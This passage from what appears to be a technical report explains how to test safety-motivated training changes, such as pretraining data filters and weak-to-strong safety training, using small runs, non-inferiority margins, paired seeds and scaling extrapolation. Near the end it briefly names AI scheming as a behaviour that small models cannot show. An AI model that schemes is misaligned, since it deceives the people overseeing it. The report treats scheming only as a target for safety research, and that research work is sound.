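Chen, Wen and Kirchner also had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The experiment did not test whether results transfer from small models to large ones, because the agent searched directly on the large model. The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of many attempts on the audit that the agent was optimizing.

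### Why the April and August results differ

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Larger open models | Early Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched on | 4-billion-parameter Qwen | models of 2 to 7 billion | the same checkpoint |
| Score during the search | one chat dataset | usually three to five benchmarks per failure | Petri |
| Methods tried on the final model | one | ten | over 50 |
| Final score | held-out preference evaluation | unseen benchmarks and Petri | Petri |
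| Result | 0.5 points, within noise | safer in all ten cases | 65%, against 72% for the released model |

Sonnet 4 is presumably much more than 4.7 times as large as the Qwen student, so size could explain the April failure, but so could several other differences. One is that the April test moved from Qwen to Claude. A change of model family doesn't always make a method fail, though, since four of the ten August transfers also crossed families, including the one with the largest size ratio.

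The April test also switched to Anthropic's production training system and comparison data, while the August methods were tested on the same kind of task at both sizes. The change in data is the best-supported explanation, because Wen, Qiu and colleagues found weak preferences on that data, and a similar method had already failed on code at the original size.

Searching on a single dataset may also have hurt. In a later experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had three teams of agents each optimize a single jailbreak benchmark. Each team did well on its own benchmark, but on average their winning methods made almost no difference on three other benchmarks. The usual August search had to improve several benchmarks at once, which favors methods that work more widely.

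The scores aren't directly comparable either, because Wen, Qiu and colleagues don't give the Sonnet 4 result as a PGR. A gain of 0.5 points could be a large or tiny share of the gap, depending on the gap's size. In August, the researchers chose models with plenty of room to improve. Anthropic also notes that they didn't test whether the gains would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a production model normally goes through. Running EM posterior on larger Qwen models with the original chat data would isolate the effect of size.

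### Safety changes during pretraining

Developers can also try to make a model safer during pretraining, for example by removing text that teaches dangerous skills. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents gave a better trade-off between suppressing the unwanted ability and keeping the others. Filtering also became more effective as models grew, so a developer who tested it only on a small model would underestimate its benefit.

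The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much filtering the training data raises the loss. If a filter removes 5% of the training tokens and the developer doesn't replace them, the loss rises by about 0.007 nat for a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, but by only 0.0014 nat, about a fifth as much, for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. This estimate assumes that the removed text was no more useful than the rest, and it doesn't measure whether the model loses a related skill, such as ordinary biology when the filter removes text about biological weapons.

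*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds written reflections to selected documents. It compares this with ordinary pretraining and with removing harmful documents, using models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. The smaller models train on 100 billion tokens (about 59 per parameter) and the larger ones on 500 billion (about 167 per parameter). If the reflections have smaller drawbacks or larger benefits in the larger models, the cause could be the extra data rather than the extra parameters.

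## How to test a safety-motivated recipe change in small runs

Suppose a developer plans to remove text about dangerous skills from the training data and uses small runs to estimate how much general capability the target model would lose. If the small runs overstate the loss, the developer will probably drop a change that would have made the model safer. People outside the company bear most of the resulting risk, and nobody discovers the mistake because the large model is never trained with the change. If the small runs understate the loss, the developer finds out in the target run and has to accept worse performance, use more compute or delay the model.

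Developers therefore find out when they underestimated the downsides of a safety change, but almost never when they overestimated them. A company that learns only from its underestimates will probably become too suspicious of safety changes over time.

### What a small run measures

König and colleagues write the treatment effect of a change as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here a is the change, y is an outcome such as loss or a test score, ψ is the recipe, and ∅ means no change. E[...] is the average over many runs, not the irreducible loss. The effect is specific to the recipe, so a data filter may reduce performance by a different amount in a billion-parameter model trained with AdamW than in a large mixture-of-experts model trained with Muon.

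König and colleagues separate four kinds of validity. An estimate has *statistical validity* if it is close to the average over many runs. It has *internal validity* if the change caused the difference, which would be doubtful if the filtered model also got a better learning rate. It has *external validity* if the effect carries over to the recipe the developer cares about, here the large one. *Construct validity* means that the experiment tests the right change and measures the right outcome. For example, a multiple-choice biology test may be a poor measure of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

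Careful small experiments can achieve statistical and internal validity, because the developer controls the whole experiment and can do many runs. But König and colleagues point out that small runs alone can't show that a result holds in larger ones. A steady trend across small models makes it more plausible that the result will hold, but only a larger run can check it.

A developer deciding whether to adopt a safety change only needs to know whether the performance loss at the target scale stays below an acceptable limit, even if the effect differs between the small run and the target scale.

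### Set the acceptable cost first

Failing to find a statistically significant loss of capability doesn't show that a change leaves capability intact, because a noisy enough test will almost never find a significant loss. Developers often accept changes on this basis, which makes a change more likely to pass if it is tested carelessly. Rejecting every change that doesn't clearly improve capability is no better, because most safety changes aren't meant to do that.

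A *non-inferiority test* avoids both problems. In the procedure described in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), the experimenter chooses the largest acceptable loss (the margin) before running anything, calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference, and accepts the change only if the interval rules out a loss larger than the margin. Researchers seem to do this rarely. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

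Tests of ability need many questions to meet a tight margin. Let p be the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly, and m the margin. If the models are truly equal, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

n = (2.49·√p/m)²

In Singh's data, a compressed model and its original typically differ on 14% of MMLU questions. At that rate, testing for a margin of 2 percentage points requires 2,164 questions, and a margin of 1 point requires 8,656. Models from separate training runs probably differ on more questions than that, so testing them would require more. Singh presents the formula as a two-sided test of whether two models are equivalent, but such a test would need about 39% more questions for the same chance of passing. The formula is correct for the one-sided test of whether a safety change lowers accuracy by more than the margin.

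### Make the comparison fair

Unequal tuning can make a safety change's performance penalty look too high or too low. If a company has tuned its standard recipe for years and the safety change inherits those settings, the penalty will look too high. If a researcher has spent months tuning a new safety method but little time on the baseline, it will look too low. Runs with and without the change should get the same number of tuning tries over the same ranges of settings. If the best setting is at the edge of a range, the developer should widen the range. At the smallest model sizes, even the hundreds of tries that Lourie and colleagues needed are practical.

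The developer also has to decide in advance what to hold constant. If a filter removes 5% of the tokens, the developer can train on less text, add new text, or repeat some of what remains, and each choice can change how much the filter appears to hurt performance. If a change slows down each training step, the comparison will miss the slowdown when both arms get the same number of tokens, but not when they get the same compute. A change that makes the model write longer answers also makes it more expensive to run, which training loss doesn't measure. The comparison should match the plan for the target run, so if that run has a fixed compute budget, both arms should get equal compute.

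The developer should test the effects of model size and training length separately. They can train several sizes with the same number of tokens per parameter, then train one of those sizes for several times as long. Otherwise, a performance loss from longer training, such as one caused by repeating filtered text, could be mistaken for an effect of model size.

### Measure the noise in pairs

The number of seeds a test needs depends on the noise, which varies a lot between setups. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 nat for a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) estimates 0.0036 nat for models that use about 51 million parameters per token. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.0002 to 0.003 nat, depending on the training settings,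 in the losses of 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on three different samples of text. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a study that ran the same code 693 times and estimated that a one-seed check would accept about one in seven useless changes.

Pairing runs by seed can reduce the noise. The two runs in a pair use the same seed and share as much of the starting values and data order as possible, and the developer analyzes the difference between them. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a short first stage of training on artificial sequences with three seeds at 3 billion parameters. The baseline averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of benchmarks, and the paired gains were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Comparing unrelated runs would have made the difference about three times as noisy, though three pairs give only a rough estimate.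 Even with pairing, the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

### Look beyond the average loss

Training small models at high learning rates, as Wortsman and colleagues did, can reveal early some failures like the three that Zhao and colleagues had at 3 billion parameters. The developer should find the highest learning rate at which the baseline and the changed recipe each still train, at several model sizes. If this limit falls faster with size for the changed recipe, the target run is at risk even if all the ordinary runs went well.

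New code can also fail at only some sizes. Sengupta found an error that, at one width, let a model see part of the next token and gave it a falsely low loss. Tests at smaller widths had missed it. A safety change that needs new code should therefore get the same checks at the target model's width, which doesn't require a full training run.

The tests of ability should include skills close to those the safety change is meant to suppress. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured loss on medical papers, biology papers, and papers from unrelated fields. Biology was the most important check for unintended damage, because a careless medical filter would also remove a lot of biology text.

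They also measured the benefit at every size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, removing individual medical tokens left the model only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents was far less effective, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the compute. The smallest model would have used roughly an 870th of the largest one's compute, so the factor of 7,000 seems to rely on extending the baseline's curve below the sizes tested. The finding that larger models benefit more doesn't depend on that exact figure.

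The smaller models did too badly on medical exams to show whether filtering had worked, so loss was the only useful measure of its benefit. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable drop in other subjects.

### A forecast from four sizes

Suppose the developer has done all this for models with about 100 million, 215 million, 460 million and one billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Their training compute spans a hundredfold range and is evenly spaced on a log scale. The safety change raises the loss by 0.005 nat at every size, and each measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.002 nat. The target model has about 32 billion parameters and will use a thousand times the compute of the largest proxy.

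The developer fits a straight line to the four differences against u, the base-10 logarithm of compute, and extends it to the target. The standard error of the forecast is

SE = σ·√(1/K + (u* − ū)²/S), where S = Σ(u_j − ū)²

Here σ is the noise in each difference, K is the number of sizes, ū is the average of their u values, and u* is the target's. Counting from the smallest proxy, the sizes are at 0, 0.67, 1.33 and 2, so ū is 1 and S is 2.22. The target is at 5, which is 4 units from the average. The standard error is

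0.002 × √(0.25 + 16/2.22) = 0.0055 nat

The best forecast is still an increase of 0.005 nat in the target's loss, but the 95% interval runs from −0.006 to 0.016, so the change might lower the loss instead. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the slope. If the developer averaged the four differences and assumed that the effect doesn't change with size, the standard error would be only 0.001.

With this much uncertainty, a developer who rejects any change forecast to raise the loss by more than 0.005 nat will reject 18% of the changes that don't raise it at all and accept 18% of those that raise it by 0.010 nat.

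This example also assumes optimistically low noise. If each difference came from two unpaired runs with Sengupta's noise, its standard deviation would be 0.005 nat and the forecast's standard error would be 0.014 nat. The interval is also calculated as if the noise were known, and it would be more than twice as wide if the developer had to estimate the noise from the scatter of the four points around the line.

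By the refitted Chinchilla formula, offsetting a 0.005-nat increase in loss takes about 4% more compute for the billion-parameter model but 14% more for the target. The developer should therefore decide before the test whether to extrapolate the loss increase itself or the extra compute needed to offset it. At the target, the interval from −0.006 to 0.016 nat corresponds to needing anywhere from 14% less compute to 50% more.

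### What more runs would buy

The next table compares ways to improve the forecast. The fifth size has about 3.2 billion parameters and uses ten times the compute of the billion-parameter model. The last column counts both arms but leaves out tuning, which could take much more compute than the final comparison.

| Design | Standard error (nat) | 95% interval (nat) | Compute, as a share of one target run |
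|---|---|---|---|
| Four sizes, one pair each | 0.0055 | −0.006 to 0.016 | 0.25% |
| Ten pairs at the smallest size, one at the others | 0.0046 | −0.004 to 0.014 | 0.27% |
| Four sizes, three pairs each | 0.0032 | −0.001 to 0.011 | 0.76% |
| Five sizes, one pair each | 0.0032 | −0.001 to 0.011 | 2.3% |
| Five sizes, three pairs each | 0.0019 | 0.001 to 0.009 | 6.8% |

If the developer had set a margin of 0.010 nat, equivalent to about 30% more compute at the target, only the last design would show that the increase in loss is below it. A margin of 5% in compute, the smallest difference Reflection AI counts, would be about 0.002 nat at the target. None of these designs could show that a change meets that margin, even if the change did not increase the loss at all.

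Repeating the smallest runs makes a fitted slope more precise for almost no extra compute, because errors at the two ends of the range affect the slope most, as the regression formulas in Lourie and colleagues show. Spreading the sizes out also helps. Placing two pairs at each end of the range and none in the middle would reduce the standard error from 0.0055 to 0.0041, but the developer could not then tell whether the true relationship is a straight line.

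Three pairs at each of the four sizes give about the same precision as adding one pair at a fifth size, for a third of the total compute. The larger run is still worth doing because more seeds can't reveal that the straight line is the wrong shape. Suppose the true loss increase follows a slight curve, 0.001 nat above the line at the smallest and largest sizes and 0.001 below it at the two in between. These deviations are half the noise in a single pair, so the four points would still look flat. But if the same curve continued to the target size, the loss increase there would be about 0.040 nat instead of 0.005.

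At the fifth size, the curve would give a loss increase of about 0.013 nat. With three pairs at every size, the forecast and the measurement should normally agree to within 0.004 nat, so a difference of 0.008 would be a clear warning. The developer should leave the fifth size out of the first fit, write down the forecast, and only then run the larger models. If the forecast holds, the developer can refit using all five sizes. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) also uses held-out sizes and repeated seeds to check whether a fitted curve predicts data it was not fitted to.

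Even if the change passes this check at ten times the compute, the target run uses a hundred times more compute than the check did. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found no consensus on how far one can safely extrapolate a fitted law. Only 13 of the papers involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

### Why careful tests are still worth running

Most changes that researchers have tested at two model sizes either helped at both or hurt at both, including all nine that Zhao and colleagues managed to train at 3 billion parameters. In *Apertus* (2025), a team building an open language model tested changes one at a time at 1.5 billion parameters, then combined the successful ones at 3 billion. The combined recipe reached the baseline's final training loss with 30 to 40% fewer tokens. These are small increases in size, though, and a change that still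 helps when model size doubles might not help after a thousandfold increase in compute.

Some evidence covers larger gaps in compute. König and colleagues cite work at DeepSeek that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies with a thousandth of the compute, the same gap as in the example. But that work predicted the performance of only one recipe. A forecast can be accurate enough for planning a run and still miss a difference of 0.005 nat between two recipes. König and colleagues say that predictions fail more often across recipes than across sizes.

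Anthropic's researchers found that ten safety-training methods developed in small open models also worked in larger ones, although an earlier method had produced no significant gain in Claude Sonnet 4.

A developer's own records may improve the forecast more than additional runs would. Suppose past comparisons show that the loss penalty from a typical change shifts by only about 0.0005 nat for each tenfold increase in compute. Combining this with the four measured differences would reduce the forecast's standard error from 0.0055 to about 0.0021. This works only if the new change resembles the earlier ones. That is doubtful if the earlier changes were mostly new activations and optimizers and the new one is a data filter. Developers should therefore keep separate records for safety changes, including the forecasts for any they rejected.

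### Changes that interact

Even a precise forecast of a change's effect applies only when the rest of the recipe matches the one tested. Sengupta combined five changes to a small model: experts, Muon, a form of linear attention, extra normalization, and a gate on the output of attention. Testing every combination would have taken 32 configurations, so Sengupta ran a balanced selection of 16, each with two seeds. The gate lowered the loss by 0.019 nat when added alone to the baseline, but it brought no benefit on average across the 16 combinations. The gate took parameters from other layers, so adding one without shrinking those layers might still help.

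The large gains mostly added up, but the largest interactions between pairs of changes were about 0.012 nat. On Sengupta's scale, that means adding one change altered the other's benefit by about 0.024 nat, nearly five times the loss increase in the worked example. The balanced selection can't fully separate these pairwise interactions from three-way interactions, so it is uncertain which changes are responsible. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar problem when the gains from separate changes added up to much less than expected.

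A team can't test every combination of components, but it can test the safety change in the recipe planned for the target run, then repeat the test with the most important undecided components switched on and off. If the team later replaces the optimizer or the data mixture, its estimate of how much the safety change reduces performance may no longer apply. Testing the safety change only after everything else is final would avoid this, but the team would then have chosen every other component to suit a model without the safety change.

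### Safety properties that small models lack

Some safety changes target behavior that small models can't show. For example, a model has to understand a good deal about its own situation before it can scheme. If a 100-million-parameter model never schemes with or without the change, the test can't measure the change's benefit, even with more seeds and better tuning. König and colleagues make the general point that researchers can't study an ability in models too small to have it.

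One option is to study a simpler substitute, as in the medical filtering experiment. Small models learn enough medicine for researchers to measure how well a filter removes it, and the same filtering method might work for knowledge about weapons. A convincing substitute for scheming is much harder to find, because a small model trained to imitate deceptive behavior may have nothing like the motives that would produce it in a large one.

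A developer can also apply the change to an existing large model through further training. The large model has the abilities that matter, but this tests a different change from the original one. For example, removing dangerous text before pretraining is very different from training a finished model to forget it. König and colleagues recommend combining several research strategies where possible, since each has different weaknesses. For a change to pretraining, a developer could measure how much the change reduces capability in small models trained from scratch and look for the safety benefit in a larger model trained further. If the larger model shows no benefit, the developer still won't know whether the idea is bad or the change came too late in training.
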